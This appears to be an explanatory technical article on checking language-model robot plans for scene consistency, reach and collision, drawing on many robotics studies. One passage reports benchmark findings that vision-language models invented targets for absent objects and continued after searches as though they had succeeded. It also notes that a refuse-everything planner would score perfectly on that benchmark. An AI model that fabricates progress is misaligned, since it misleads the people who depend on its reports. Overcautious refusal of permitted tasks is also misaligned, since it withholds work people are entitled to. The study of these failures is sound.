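# Checking language-model plans for robots against the physical world

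## Where language-model plans for robots go wrong, and when they can be checked

A language-model planner is a large language model that turns an instruction, such as "bring me an apple", into a sequence of robot actions. The model chooses from a library of skills, which are short actions the robot can already perform, and other software turns each skill into movement. The model is useful because it supplies general knowledge of everyday tasks that engineers would otherwise have to program. But a plan can read well and still not be feasible, meaning that the robot cannot physically carry it out in the given scene. Engineers therefore add checkers, which are modules that accept or reject a plan, a motion or an outcome.

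### From an instruction to a list of skills

An early system of this kind was SayCan, which Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, ran on a mobile robot in a kitchen. They proposed 551 skills in seven families, among them picking, placing, opening drawers and driving to a location. Each skill has a short text label ("pick up the can") and a value function, a learned estimate of how likely the skill is to succeed from the robot's current state. At every step the program scores every skill:

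score = p(the label is a useful next step, given the instruction and the steps so far) × p(the skill succeeds from here)

The language model supplies the left-hand probability, and the value function supplies the right-hand one. The robot runs the skill with the highest score, the program adds the skill's label to the prompt, and the loop repeats until "done" scores highest.

Many later systems let the model write the plan and constrain only its form. *Lang2Manip* (Ud Din, Rosell and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated system with a library of four actions: pick, place, move and push. The prompt combines the user's request, fixed rules for the output format, and a text description of the scene that states which objects are present and how they are arranged. The model returns a structured list of actions with their arguments, such as the object to grasp and the direction to grasp it from.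 Separate modules then compute the grasp, the joint angles and the path.

### What the text leaves out

Ahn and colleagues give the example of someone who has spilled a drink and asks for help. A language model may well suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is no use if the room has none or the robot cannot work one. Restricting the model to a skill library removes actions the robot could never carry out, but the model can still suggest actions that don't suit the current scene. The right steps for "bring me an apple" depend on whether an apple is in view and whether the robot is already holding one. SayCan's value function took the scene into account by scoring "pick up the apple" high when the camera image contained an apple and low when the robot was crossing an empty space.

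A robot's reach is harder to put into words because it depends on the lengths and limits of the arm's joints and on where the robot stands. Adding images does not solve this by itself. Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2025) found in *PhysVLM* that vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text, often gave impractical answers because they did not understand what a robot can physically reach. They addressed this by giving the model a map of the reachable space.

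Including coordinates in the prompt does not ensure that the plan is physically feasible. The Lang2Manip scene description includes object positions, dimensions and the robot's joint configuration, yet Ud Din and colleagues describe the resulting plan as independent of the robot and concerned with logical order, not geometric feasibility. Checking whether the robot can reach a shelf requires inverse kinematics, the calculation of joint angles that put its hand at a wanted position and orientation. Checking whether the way there is clear requires a motion planner, which searches for a collision-free path between two robot positions.

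Stronger general models have not solved the problem. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which issued gripper commands directly from camera images, beat every trained robot controller in the comparison but averaged only 22.48% success over 42 simulated tasks. The best trained controller reached 19.34%.

### One instruction, five faults

Given the instruction "put the mug in the cupboard", a planner might return four steps: find the mug, pick up the mug, go to the cupboard, place the mug on the shelf. The plan looks right, but here are five ways it can fail.

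| Fault | What happens to the four-step plan | Where the fault lies | When a check can first catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mug is present | There is nothing to find | Plan | Before motion |
| The cupboard door is shut | The plan lacks a step to open it | Plan | Before motion |
| The shelf is out of reach | No joint angles bring the hand to the shelf | Plan | Before motion |
| A kettle blocks the path | The arm would hit the kettle on its way | Plan | Before motion |
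| The mug slips from the gripper | The steps were right and the grip failed | Execution | During motion |

The table separates planning failures from execution failures, as *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) does. In a planning failure, the intended action is already inappropriate before the robot starts, while in an execution failure, an attempted action does not produce the intended outcome. The two kinds of failure need different repairs. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares a robot that drops the cloth it should collect with one that grasps the basket instead. A better grip would help the first robot but not the second, which chose the wrong target.

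Telling a planning failure from an execution failure after the event is harder than the definitions suggest. *REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) proposes a test in which a language model goes through the subgoals in order and uses a summary of the robot's observations at the end of each to judge whether the robot met it. If the model answers no, the program looks for an execution failure. If the robot met every subgoal and the task still failed, the plan was probably wrong. In one case, the robot carried out every step successfully, but the water stayed cold because the plan had it put the pot on the fourth stove burner and turn on the second.

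In the mug example, the test classifies the slip correctly. It does worse with the shut door. The robot fails to place the mug, so the program searches for an execution failure, although the cause is a step missing from the plan. The explanation it then generates may still mention the door. The test suits plans that run to the end but achieve the wrong thing, and is much weaker for plans that get stuck.

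Lists of planning errors can also leave out geometry. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) uses five types: a wrong object, a wrong state or placement, a wrong order, a missing subtask, and subtasks that contradict each other. The shut door is a missing subtask. The high shelf and the kettle do not fit comfortably into any of the five, because the wording of the plan matches the request and the plan fails only because of the geometry. A checker trained or tested on only those five types has had little exposure to such failures.

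### Choosing actions and movements together

Roboticists were working on how to choose a robot's actions and movements together well before language models arrived. They call this task and motion planning, and its aim is a plan in which every step has a feasible motion. In *Integrated Task and Motion Planning*, Garrett, Chitnis and colleagues (2020) give the example of a robot that must put a pot on a stove burner. A planner that ignores geometry produces only a skeleton, which is a list of actions without the physical details: move to the pot, pick it up, carry it, place it. A task and motion planner must also find the robot's joint positions at each stage, the grasp, the pot's exact resting place and the paths in between. These values must work together, since the grasp the robot uses to lift the pot must also allow it to set the pot down. If a kettle occupies the burner, no safe values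 exist, and the planner needs a different skeleton that moves the kettle first. Because geometry can change the list of actions in this way, planning the actions and movements separately cannot solve the general problem.

Garrett and colleagues limit their survey to worlds whose state is completely known and in which actions always have their predicted effect. A robot looking at a kitchen through a camera has incomplete information about it, and its actions can have unexpected effects, so a plan that passes every geometric test beforehand can still go wrong.

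### Before motion, during motion, after a step

Qin and colleagues point out that the timing of a check determines which problems it can catch and what sort of report it produces.

Rejecting a plan before the robot moves wastes only time. An object recogniser can check whether the mug is there and whether the door is open, and inverse kinematics can test whether the arm can reach the shelf. A collision checker tests whether the robot's body in a given position would overlap anything in its model of the scene, so it can detect that the robot would hit the kettle. These checks usually produce a verdict or a ranking of candidate plans.

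During motion, a constraint detector, usually a VLM, repeatedly checks whether the mug is still in the gripper. It has to be fast, because a stop signal is of little use after the movement ends. After the step, a success detector checks whether the mug is standing on the shelf. It can use the full record of the movement, so it has the best chance of explaining a failure.

A check before the grasp cannot find the slip, because the slip has not happened yet. The other faults can also appear after the plan has passed its checks, if someone shuts the door or puts down a kettle. Late detection makes faults worse. In another of Liu and colleagues' cases, a robot dropped a pot full of water 36 seconds into the task and carried on towards the stove. The failure became apparent only at 44 seconds, when the robot tried to put down the pot it was no longer holding. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon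 Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the general pattern, in which an early error may have no effect until a later contact with an object triggers a failure. For example, a wrong estimate of the shelf's height does no harm until the mug hits the shelf's edge.

Pacaud and colleagues use a single VLM at two of these moments. It checks the plan against an image of the starting scene, and checks each subtask using images taken before and after. It would therefore not detect a mug slipping halfway to the cupboard until the subtask ended.

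### What a wrong verdict costs

A false acceptance occurs when the checker passes something that is infeasible, violated or failed. A false rejection occurs when it rejects or raises an alarm over something that was fine. If a collision checker falsely accepts the path past the kettle, the arm hits the kettle, and if a success detector falsely accepts the final step, the robot moves on while the mug is on the floor. Navasardyan and colleagues note that developers also use such verdicts as training rewards and data filters, so a wrong pass can leave a failed attempt in the training data as a good example. False rejections cause replanning, stops and restarts, and sometimes keep the robot from finishing a task that it could have completed.

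Which mistake is worse depends on the robot's job. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) rates failure to recognise a patient's or radiographer's request to stop as a high hazard, because the robot keeps moving. It rates an accidental stop, which interrupts the work and may worry the patient, as a low hazard.

A missed fault matters more when the check runs only once, before the robot moves, because there is no later update to catch it. For a monitor that updates continually, *Goal-oriented Communication for Fast and Robust Robotic Fault Detection and Recovery* (2026) argues that a missed fault mostly means a delay, since the next update can usually catch it, while a false alarm at worst triggers an emergency stop and replanning.

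Where failures cost only time, false rejections can easily outweigh the benefit of a monitor. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, studied simulated robot arms under learned controllers, with an alarm that stops the attempt, resets the scene and starts again. They derived the false-alarm rate at which such a monitor merely breaks even:

break-even rate = (share of attempts that fail ÷ share that succeed) × (average saving per failure ÷ extra cost of a false alarm)

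A monitor saves execution time by stopping doomed attempts early, but saves none on the failures it misses. The time lost to a false alarm includes a reset and a whole new attempt. Even an ideal detector that recognised every failure immediately would break even at a false-alarm rate of only 2.0–3.3%, partly because successes are much more common than failures. On the harder set of tasks, one of the two controllers failed in 66 of 481 attempts, so for every failure to catch there were more than six successful attempts that a monitor could wrongly interrupt.

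That allowance is specific to the cost model. Every failure in the experiment ran until the 220-step time limit, and the formula has no term for a broken mug or an injured person. A robot that can cause such harm could justify many more false alarms.

### A breakdown of errors, and how far to trust it

Figures on how often each kind of fault occurs tend to come from very small experiments. Ud Din and colleagues ran Lang2Manip 20 times on one simulated task, putting a marker and an eraser in a holder, with the objects in random starting positions. The robot succeeded in 17 trials (85%) and failed in 3. Language-model errors, such as malformed output, missing arguments or an inconsistent order of actions, occurred in 2 trials (10%). Motion planning succeeded in 92% of "cases". The researchers attribute most failures to unreachable grasps or to the language model's incorrect reasoning about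 poses (positions and orientations), but then conclude that "symbolic errors dominate failures rather than the geometric layer".

The numbers do not support that conclusion or the opposite one. Only three trials failed, so "most" means two or three, and Ud Din and colleagues do not state whether the two trials with language-model errors were among them. The 92% cannot be a share of the 20 trials, because 92% of 20 is not a whole number, so "cases" must refer to something else, perhaps single motions. If each trial needed four motions and each motion failed independently 8% of the time, about 28% of trials would include a failed motion, nearly twice the 15% that actually failed. Replanning may explain the difference, since the system reports inverse-kinematics failures back to the language model, but Ud Din and colleagues do not report how often it rescued a trial. The overall success rate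 is also uncertain, since 17 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 64% to 95%.

The contradiction probably comes from counting the same event in two ways. When the language model supplies a pose at the edge of the workspace, the geometric software reports the failure. The fault is then counted as geometric if failures are sorted by the module that raised the error, but as the language model's if they are sorted by the module that produced the bad number. Anyone auditing such a system would want the log to record both modules.

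In *Design and Evaluation of LLM Chaining-Based Task Planning*, Sim, Da Mota Bruno and Hagiwara (2026) tested a planner on ten household tasks using a physical Toyota service robot. The planner produced a valid sequence for all ten tasks, but the robot completed six. The researchers describe three of the four failures: the object detector missed a bottle under the room's lighting, the robot did not identify a person who was in view throughout the 30-second search, and an accumulated position error left the robot in the wrong place. They note that ten trials are enough to identify parts that fail but too few to estimate how often they do.

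When a robot's detector finds no mug, the robot cannot tell whether the mug is missing or, like the bottle, present but undetected. Lang2Manip could not have had this problem, because its scene description came directly from the simulator's record of where everything was.

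## Check that the plan matches the scene the robot sees

The easiest way to check a plan is to compare it with what is in front of the robot. Engineers either turn camera images into a list of objects and give the list to the language-model planner, or show a VLM the image and the finished plan and ask whether the two agree. Both methods depend on perception software, which can miss objects, mislabel them or report objects that are not there.

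### From a camera image to named positions

The usual first step is to run an open-vocabulary detector, which takes an image and some names and draws a box around each object it matches to a name. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia et al., 2022) used a detector called MDETR and gave it one caption naming every object that might be on the table. MDETR searches for what the caption describes, so if the caption omits "kettle", the detector will probably miss the kettle even when it is in plain view.

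A box also includes some background. The pixel at the centre of a bowl's box may show the bottom of the bowl, and the centre of a ring's box shows the table. Segmentation reduces this problem by marking which pixels belong to the object. In *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), language models write short robot programs that call a segmentation model, SAM 3, with a text label.

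Pixels have no distance, and a large shape in an image may be a large object, a near one or both. A depth camera resolves this by measuring how far away each pixel's surface is. For a pixel at column u and row v with depth z, the position relative to the camera is:

x = (u − c₁) × z ÷ f

y = (v − c₂) × z ÷ f

Here f is the focal length in pixels, and (c₁, c₂) is the pixel on the camera's central axis. The program then rotates and shifts the point (x, y, z) to account for the camera's position and angle, which gives a position relative to the robot's base. Small errors in these inputs matter. With a focal length of 600 pixels and an object 80 cm away, a box centre that is 15 pixels off shifts the object's estimated position by 2 cm. A one-degree error in the camera's assumed angle shifts it by another 1.4 cm.

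The last step is to estimate pose, because a gripper needs an orientation as well as a position. Some systems estimate the pose of the object itself. Others estimate the pose of the hand directly, including *HATS* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a four-arm system in which a person steers two arms and software runs the other two. The program converts the depth image into a cloud of 3D points, and a grasp detector proposes many candidate grasps. The program finds the largest cluster of candidates, averages their positions, and takes the orientation of the candidate nearest that average. To find where to put an object down, the program has a VLM pick a single pixel and applies the depth calculation to it.

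### Putting the list into the planner's prompt

The planner often needs only the objects' names. In Huang and colleagues' tabletop system, the bounding boxes went to the pick-and-place software. For a stacking task, the prompt listed the objects visible now and those seen earlier but no longer visible. After every action, the program added updated lists and a note on whether the action had succeeded, and the model wrote the next action.

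Their kitchen robot used a shorter form, with a bracketed note such as "scene: coke can, apple" after a step. Worked examples in the prompt showed the model how to use the note. In one, the task is to move a drink, and the robot goes looking for water. The note lists tea, grapefruit soda and kettle chips, but no water, and in the next step the robot picks up the soda.

An earlier system, Socratic Models, gave the planner a list of detected objects only once, at the start of the task. Huang and colleagues fed scene descriptions back to the planner throughout the task, in two forms. Passive descriptions arrive automatically in a fixed format. Active descriptions answer questions the planner generates, such as what is in the drawer. A person or a visual question-answering model can supply these answers, though in their experiments it was always a person. They present the active form as a case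 study, without success rates.

A supplied description requires no queries from the planner but covers only what its designer chose to include. If it lists objects but not whether doors are open, the planner in the mug example gets no information that the cupboard is shut. A requested description can cover anything, but only if the planner sends the right query. When the planner wrongly treats the door as open, nothing prompts it to check, so queries are a poor safeguard against confident mistakes.

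### How much repeated looking helped

Huang and colleagues tested the tabletop system on a real arm with two tasks, running each ten times. In one, the robot had to finish a stack of three blocks, two of which were already stacked. In the other, it had to sort fruit from bottles on a cluttered plate.

| What the planner received | Finish the stack | Sort fruit from bottles | Both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
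| Object list once, at the start | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Object lists throughout | 40% | 50% | 45% |
| Success reports throughout | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Both throughout | 100% | 80% | 90% |

The stacking task shows why the robot must check the scene more than once. The upper block hid the lower one from the camera, so the first object list contained two blocks instead of three. A planner using that list might put the loose block on the stack, which finishes the task, or put the upper block on the loose one, which leaves out the hidden block. Updated object lists correct the second mistake, because the hidden block comes into view once the robot lifts the one above it. The planner can learn of a missed grasp only from success reports, which do not reveal hidden blocks. With both kinds of feedback, the robot could recover from a hidden block or a missed grasp.

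The difference between 45% and 40% is one run in 20, which could easily be chance. The rise to 90%, or 18 of 20 runs, is too large to attribute to chance. How much success reports contributed to that rise depends on how often grasps missed. Huang and colleagues deliberately added random errors to the robot's aim. The main text gives those errors a standard deviation of 4 mm, while the appendix gives 1.5 cm for stacking and 0.7 cm for sorting. The largest errors would carry the gripper past the edge of a 4 cm block under the appendix's figures, but not under the main text's.

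Adding feedback also raised success in a simulated version with eight tasks and 50 episodes per task, but the gains were smaller. Average success across the tasks was 38% with the object list alone, 43% with success reports added, and 51% with a running list of completed subgoals in place of the success reports. The simulator supplied the feedback, so perception errors did not affect these results.

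The kitchen test ran SayCan, the system that scores each skill by usefulness and chance of success, with and without feedback in 120 evaluations. SayCan alone completed 30.8%. Success reports raised this to 48.7%, and adding object labels raised it to 60.4%. The 120 evaluations were probably split among the three versions, about 40 each, since 48.7% of 120 is not a whole number. When people deliberately disrupted the robot, object labels raised completion from 25% to 75% on tasks that combined driving and handling but left it at 44.4% on drawer tasks.

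People typed those object labels, so 60.4% shows what near-perfect recognition could achieve. An appendix compares two learned detectors on ten kitchen episodes. ViLD had a precision of 85.7% (the share of reported objects that were really there) and a recall of 72.0% (the share of real objects that it reported). MDETR had a precision of 39.6% and a recall of 87.5%. ViLD's missed detections would make a planner give up on objects that were present, while MDETR's false detections would let it plan to use objects that were not there.

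### Comparing the finished plan with the picture

An object list can be correct and still leave out a detail the plan depends on. Hu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, asked a robot to bring an empty plate when the only plate held an apple and a banana. Their version of SayCan began by picking up the plate without removing the fruit. They also point out that a detector won't find a can of cola inside a closed refrigerator, although the planner should respond by opening the door. They instead gave the image directly to a VLM, GPT-4V, and had it write the plan. Across eight real-robot tasks that required this sort of judgement, this method succeeded in 80% of trials, compared with 13% for SayCan.

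Showing the planner the picture does not guarantee that its plan agrees with the picture. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a separate plan checker. Before any program is written, a VLM receives the starting image, the task, the objects in scope, the names of the available skills and the whole plan. Its prompt asks for four kinds of fault:

- a step that assumes something the image contradicts, such as an absent carton or a closed drawer that is already open
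- a missing earlier step, such as opening a container before putting something in it
- steps in an impossible order, such as placing before picking
- an object or skill that is not among those available.

The checker returns "pass", "ambiguous" or "fail" with a confidence value. Its prompt includes an instruction to answer "ambiguous" when the picture is dark, blurred or hard to read. For each fault, the checker gives the step, the evidence and a suggested correction. The planner then revises the plan, and the cycle repeats until the plan passes or reaches the revision limit.

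In the mug example, this check should catch the missing mug and the shut cupboard door. It doesn't test whether the arm can reach the target or would hit something on the way, though it might detect a kettle standing on top of the target, since the prompt mentions obstructed objects. The checker uses the same image as the planner, so neither can detect anything hidden from the camera.

The evidence that the checker helps is indirect. On LIBERO-PRO, a set of simulated tasks, Zhang and colleagues' complete execution system succeeded in 36.3% of trials, against 23.2% for a simpler program-writing agent with the same basic skills. The complete system also screened its code, verified each step, diagnosed failures and retried, so the 13-point gain can't be attributed to the checker alone.

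### What the robot fails to see

Hidden objects were a common cause of failure in Huang and colleagues' tabletop tests when the robot looked only once. Clutter made even partly visible objects harder to detect. The researchers' list of previously seen objects helps when an object becomes hidden behind others, but it cannot include an object the camera has never seen. The robot can check for such an object only by moving the camera or opening the container.

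Wrong labels are harder to notice, because the list looks complete. Zhang and colleagues warn in a prompt that small, similar packages are often confused in the fixed camera's wide view, for example cream cheese with milk or butter. They recommend a closer look with the camera on the robot's wrist. Their programs also ask a VLM to confirm that the located object is the right one. If every attempt fails, the program must abandon the step rather than guess a position from the depth image. This check will sometimes reject the right object, but it is meant to keep the robot from grasping the wrong one.

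Transparent objects cause a different problem. Light from a depth camera may pass through a glass and return from the table behind it, or reflect away and not return. The detector can then draw a correct box around the glass while the depth calculation gives a point on the table, or no point. The text list contains "glass" in either case, so the error does not appear in the planner's prompt.

A description also becomes outdated if someone moves the mug after the robot has looked, because the list still gives the mug's old location. Lin and colleagues reuse stored plans to save time. Before each episode, their program compares the new perception results with what the stored plan expects, such as the number of grasps found, and a mismatch triggers replanning. A count is a weak test, though, because a scene with one mug and a scene with one bottle could produce the same number.

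### Objects and relations that models invent

Even an accurate list of objects does not keep a planner from using objects that are not on it. Huang and colleagues saw their planner sometimes ignore the feedback and propose skills for absent objects. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) measured this problem by giving 12 language models an accurate text list of a simulated scene and a task that did not fit it. In the hardest condition, none of the objects the task needed was present, so the right response was to produce no goal. In the household simulator VirtualHome, GPT-4o mentioned 61% of the missing objects in its goals. Across the models, the figure ranged from 20% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 71% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

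The models did better in a second simulator, BEHAVIOR, where no model's error rate exceeded 26%. Its instructions are more literal, naming the objects to move and where to put them. VirtualHome includes tasks such as writing an email, where the model has to work out which objects are needed and tends to fill in the usual ones. When both the soap and the washing machine were missing, models tended to include the washing machine in their plans anyway and leave out the soap.

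A simple program could catch many of these errors by comparing each name in the plan with the list, but it would misjudge two of Chakraborty and colleagues' examples. In one, a model wrote "bucket" when the list contained "pail", so an exact comparison would reject the plan even though the object was there. In the other, a different model was asked to turn on a missing washing machine and turned on the shower instead. That plan would pass because the shower was on the list. To catch the substitution, the program would also have to compare the plan with the instruction.

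Newer models given real images have the same weakness. For *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) used 1,250 images from five robotics datasets to write 6,069 instructions that a robot should decline or question. Some named an absent object, and others assumed a false state, such as asking the robot to turn off a monitor that was already off. The best of six VLMs, Gemini 2.5 Flash, declined or questioned 39.0% of the instructions. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a model built for robots, did so for 16.5%. Absent objects were the easiest category, but the six models together declined only 41.3% of those instructions. GPT-5.4's failures included 430 responses that invented a target and 287 that planned a search and then continued as though it had succeeded.

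Much of this seems to depend on what the prompt permits. When Yeke and colleagues added an explicit policy on when not to act, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 went from declining 18.2% of a 1,000-instruction sample to 90.8%, and GPT-5.4 Mini went from 15.4% to 88.3%. GPT-5.4 declined less often with greater reasoning effort, perhaps because it used the extra effort to find workarounds. Every instruction in the test called for holding back, so a planner that refused everything would have scored 100%. The test therefore did not measure how many good instructions the new prompt would make a robot refuse. Another VLM had also described the images the instructions came from, so some of the "absent" objects may have been present.

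Planners also need to know how objects are arranged. *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests models with multiple-choice questions about direction, distance and size in simulated household scenes. From a single image, GPT-6 Astra answered 82.1% correctly, up from 64.7% for GPT-5. Gemini 3 scored 77.8% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 70.5%, while guessing would give 25%. On questions that required several views, GPT-6 Astra's score fell to 74.4%.

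Pointing to the right place, which a robot needs for the depth calculation, is also harder than choosing the right answer. Chen and colleagues tested pointing only on open-weight models, and the best placed its point inside the target region in 44.8% of cases. A model that is better at answering questions can be worse at pointing. The smaller of two Molmo2 models beat the larger on questions about the robot tasks, 53.0% to 50.0%, but pointed correctly only 26.8% of the time, compared with 44.6% for the larger model. Anyone choosing a VLM to locate objects would therefore have to test its pointing.

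In *EmbodimentSemantic*, Jaber, S N and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe the whole arrangement of objects at once as a scene graph, which is a list of statements such as "bowl, on top of, stove". They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect list. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.57 with a fixed camera and 0.38 with a camera on the robot's wrist. It nearly always named the right kinds of relation but often attached them to the wrong objects. Scene graphs can also be used to test a sequence of actions.

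Those scores probably exaggerate the errors. The images were only 128 pixels square, and the benchmark defined "left" and "in front" by the simulator's axes, which might not match the view in the image, so a model could describe the picture correctly and still lose marks. The choice of axes doesn't affect relations such as "on top of" and "contains", yet their average scores were even lower, at 0.20 and 0.15. These relations determine whether a robot must first lift one object off another.

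### Why later geometric checks inherit these errors

Inverse kinematics and collision checking use the robot's model of the scene. If that model is wrong, they can give the wrong result even when the calculations are correct.

| Error in the scene model | What the plan check does | What the reach and collision checks do |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misses the kettle | Passes the plan | Pass a path through the kettle |
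| The detector reports a kettle that is not there | May demand a step to move it | Reject a clear path |
| A jar carries the label "mug" | Passes the plan | Pass a feasible grasp of the jar |
| The mug's position is 3 cm off | Passes the plan | Test a grasp beside the mug |
| Someone has moved the mug | Passes the plan | Test a grasp at the old place |

Suppose a collision checker receives only the objects found by a detector with ViLD's recall of 72%. If one kettle blocks the path, the detector will miss it 28% of the time, and even a flawless checker will then accept the blocked path. With three obstacles and independent misses, the detector will find all three only 37% of the time. Real detectors tend to miss several objects together in cluttered scenes, where collisions are also more likely.

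Perception errors can also appear in the log as other kinds of failure. Zhang and colleagues warn that one grasp-planning function returns positions relative to the camera. A program that treats them as positions in the room sends the gripper to a point behind the camera, and the inverse kinematics fails. The log then records the object as unreachable, although it may be well within reach.

Better information about the target helps, but it doesn't fix other faults. Chen and colleagues used the simulator's record to mark the correct target in the image. This raised a learned robot controller's success rate from 41.6% to 60.3% in new arrangements, and from 16.1% to 38.0% when the arrangement was familiar but the instruction asked for a different object.

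Engineers can partly avoid the dependence on labels by giving the collision checker the raw depth points. The checker can then detect a kettle that has no label, though it may miss a glass or the hidden far side of an object. Engineers can allow for small position errors by adding a safety margin around each object or by having the robot use touch. Huang and colleagues' arm stopped 15 cm above its target and descended until it measured a contact force of 5 newtons, because the depth camera's height readings were too noisy to trust.

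## Check each motion for reach and collision

Even if a plan agrees with the scene, the arm must be able to make the movements it requires. Software works out these movements one command at a time. For the last command in the mug example, which might be place(mug, shelf), the software checks the command's format and preconditions, solves inverse kinematics for the final position, tests that position for collisions, searches for a path, and tests points along the path. It can reject the command at any of these stages, before sending anything to the motors.

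### Checking the command before the geometry

*Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (Hong, Wei and Zhang, 2026) describes a kitchen robot whose language model can act only through commands of this kind. The model sends each command as a tool call, a structured request to another program, in a standard format named the Model Context Protocol. A server checks the call against a schema that defines the command's required fields, their types and the limits on numbers such as a tilt angle. It also checks that every object the call names exists in the current scene model. A call that fails any check never reaches the motion planner.

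The tests take almost no computation, and they stop calls that name invented objects. They can't catch a wrong choice between two real cups, because both are in the scene model. When an instruction fits two cups, Hong and colleagues let the language model query the scene or ask the user, but not call any tool that moves the arm. If the instruction is still ambiguous after that, the task stops.

Preconditions concern the state of the robot and the scene. The place command makes sense only if the gripper is holding the mug, and motion-planning software usually keeps a record of what the gripper holds. PickNik's *Interacting with the Planning Scene*, part of the documentation for the commercial package MoveIt Pro, lists functions that report whether the robot is holding an object and which one. But if the mug slips out on the way, the software still lists it as held until a sensor reading corrects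 the record.

Another precondition is that the information is recent. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which every tool call cites the camera observation it relies on. An observation expires after 120 seconds or as soon as the robot moves, and the software refuses any call that cites an expired one.

A valid place command still contains no geometry. Hong and colleagues' software expands it into four stages: generate a pose for the mug on the target surface, approach that pose, open the gripper, and retreat. Every stage needs checking, since a gripper that can set a mug down between two jars may be unable to back out.

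### Solving for the joint angles

A flat arm with two links shows how inverse kinematics gets from a hand position to joint angles. If the links have lengths L₁ and L₂ and the hand must be a distance r from the shoulder, the elbow must bend by an angle θ away from straight, where:

cos θ = (r² − L₁² − L₂²) ÷ (2 × L₁ × L₂)

With links of 40 cm and 35 cm and a shelf 70 cm away, cos θ is 0.74 and the elbow bends by about 42 degrees. It can bend either way, so there are two solutions. With the shelf 80 cm away, the formula gives a cosine of 1.28. No angle has a cosine above 1, so the shelf is out of reach.

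A real arm must also put the hand in the required orientation and stay within each joint's limits. An arm with six joints usually has several solutions for a reachable pose, and one with seven usually has infinitely many, because the elbow can swing while the hand stays still. Many solvers start from a guess and adjust the joint angles step by step. If the solver fails, the pose may be out of reach or the guess may have been poor, so engineers run the solver from many starting guesses.

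Reach calculations that ignore the surroundings accept too many positions. *ModuLoop* (Yoon, Lee and Sim, 2026) had GPT-4o propose hand positions for calibrating a camera with a UR3, a small industrial arm. Inverse kinematics discarded the positions without a solution, and a simulator sorted the rest into reachable, colliding and unreachable. The next prompt included these results. *ModuLoop* also compared three ways of finding reachable positions. A calculation from the arm's link geometry and joint limits was 56.67% accurate. Verifying the solutions on the physical arm raised this to 83.33%, and the simulator, which also tests for collisions, reached 100%. The percentages match 17, 25 and 30 positions out of 30, so the sample may have been small.

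An arm that can reach a pose may still be unable to finish the job from there. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents*, had a language-model agent work out how to open an air fryer's drawer with a real arm. A person would take the drawer's hanging handle from the front. The arm could reach it that way, but one of its joints would have been almost at its limit, leaving no room for the pull. The agent instead took the handle from above and pulled the drawer out in 3 cm steps.

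### Testing one position for overlap

The next test checks the whole arm for collisions. A configuration is the full set of the robot's joint values, so a seven-joint arm's configuration is a list of seven numbers. Configuration space is the set of all such lists. Each obstacle in the room rules out the region of this space where some part of the robot would touch it. Each configuration is a single point in the space, and a collision-free motion is a curve that stays out of the ruled-out regions.

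Signed distance measures how much room a position has. It is positive outside an obstacle, zero on its surface and negative inside it. Rath, Jindal and Thomas (2026), in *Towards Kinematic Actionable Infeasibility Detection in Motion Planning*, define it for a robot in configuration q as:

sdf(q) = the smallest value of φᵢ(a), over every point a of the robot and every obstacle i

Here φᵢ(a) is the signed distance from point a to obstacle i. The robot is in collision if sdf(q) is zero or less.

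Measuring from every point on a robot's surface would be slow, so engineers replace the surface with simple shapes. *cuArms* (2026), a planner for several arms working together, models robots, grippers and held objects as groups of spheres. A sphere's clearance is the signed distance at its centre minus its radius. If a forearm sphere has a radius of 6 cm and its centre is 10 cm from the kettle, the clearance is 4 cm. A program can compute the distances for the whole room in advance and store them on a grid, so checking each sphere takes one lookup and one subtraction.

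The shapes used to represent objects affect the result of a collision check. Shapes that enclose the object are safe but take up extra room, and *Hardware-Accelerated Ray Tracing for Discrete and Continuous Collision Detection on GPUs* (2024) notes that spheres and capsules may be too conservative in tight spaces. Shapes smaller than the object cause the check to accept some motions that would collide. Hong and colleagues represent objects with predefined cylinders. A cylinder that fits a mug's body leaves out the handle, while one wide enough for the handle fills space that the gripper may need.

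Once the gripper closes on the mug, the software must attach the mug to the model of the hand so that the two move together. Otherwise it will accept a path on which the hand clears the shelf but the mug hits the shelf's edge. After the gripper releases the mug, the software must detach the mug from the hand model and leave it in the scene as an obstacle.

Depth cameras record the robot's arm along with its surroundings. If the arm's points stay in the depth data, the checker finds the arm in collision with itself at every position and rejects every motion. MPlib's *Collision Avoidance*, a guide to a planning library, tells users to delete the robot's own points from the data.

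### Searching for a path

The arm now has a start and a goal configuration, and the motion planner must connect them. Trying every configuration is impractical because seven joints with 100 settings each give 100 trillion combinations.

Most planners therefore sample configurations. A common method, the rapidly-exploring random tree, picks a random configuration, finds the nearest one already in the tree, and takes a short step from there towards the random one. If the step is free of collisions, the planner adds its endpoint to the tree. Sundaralingam, Murali and Birchfield (2026), in *cuRoboV2-Fast*, first try a straight line through configuration space. If that line is not enough, their planner grows one tree from the start and another from the goal until the two meet. An optimiser then smooths the route and sets its timing.

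The timing matters because a collision-free path can still require more torque than the motors can produce. In one simulated transfer, Sundaralingam and colleagues raised the load from 100 g to 800 g. The planner then moved joint 5 more and joint 2 less, because joint 2 didn't have enough torque for the original path. A robot may therefore need a different path for a full pan than for an empty mug.

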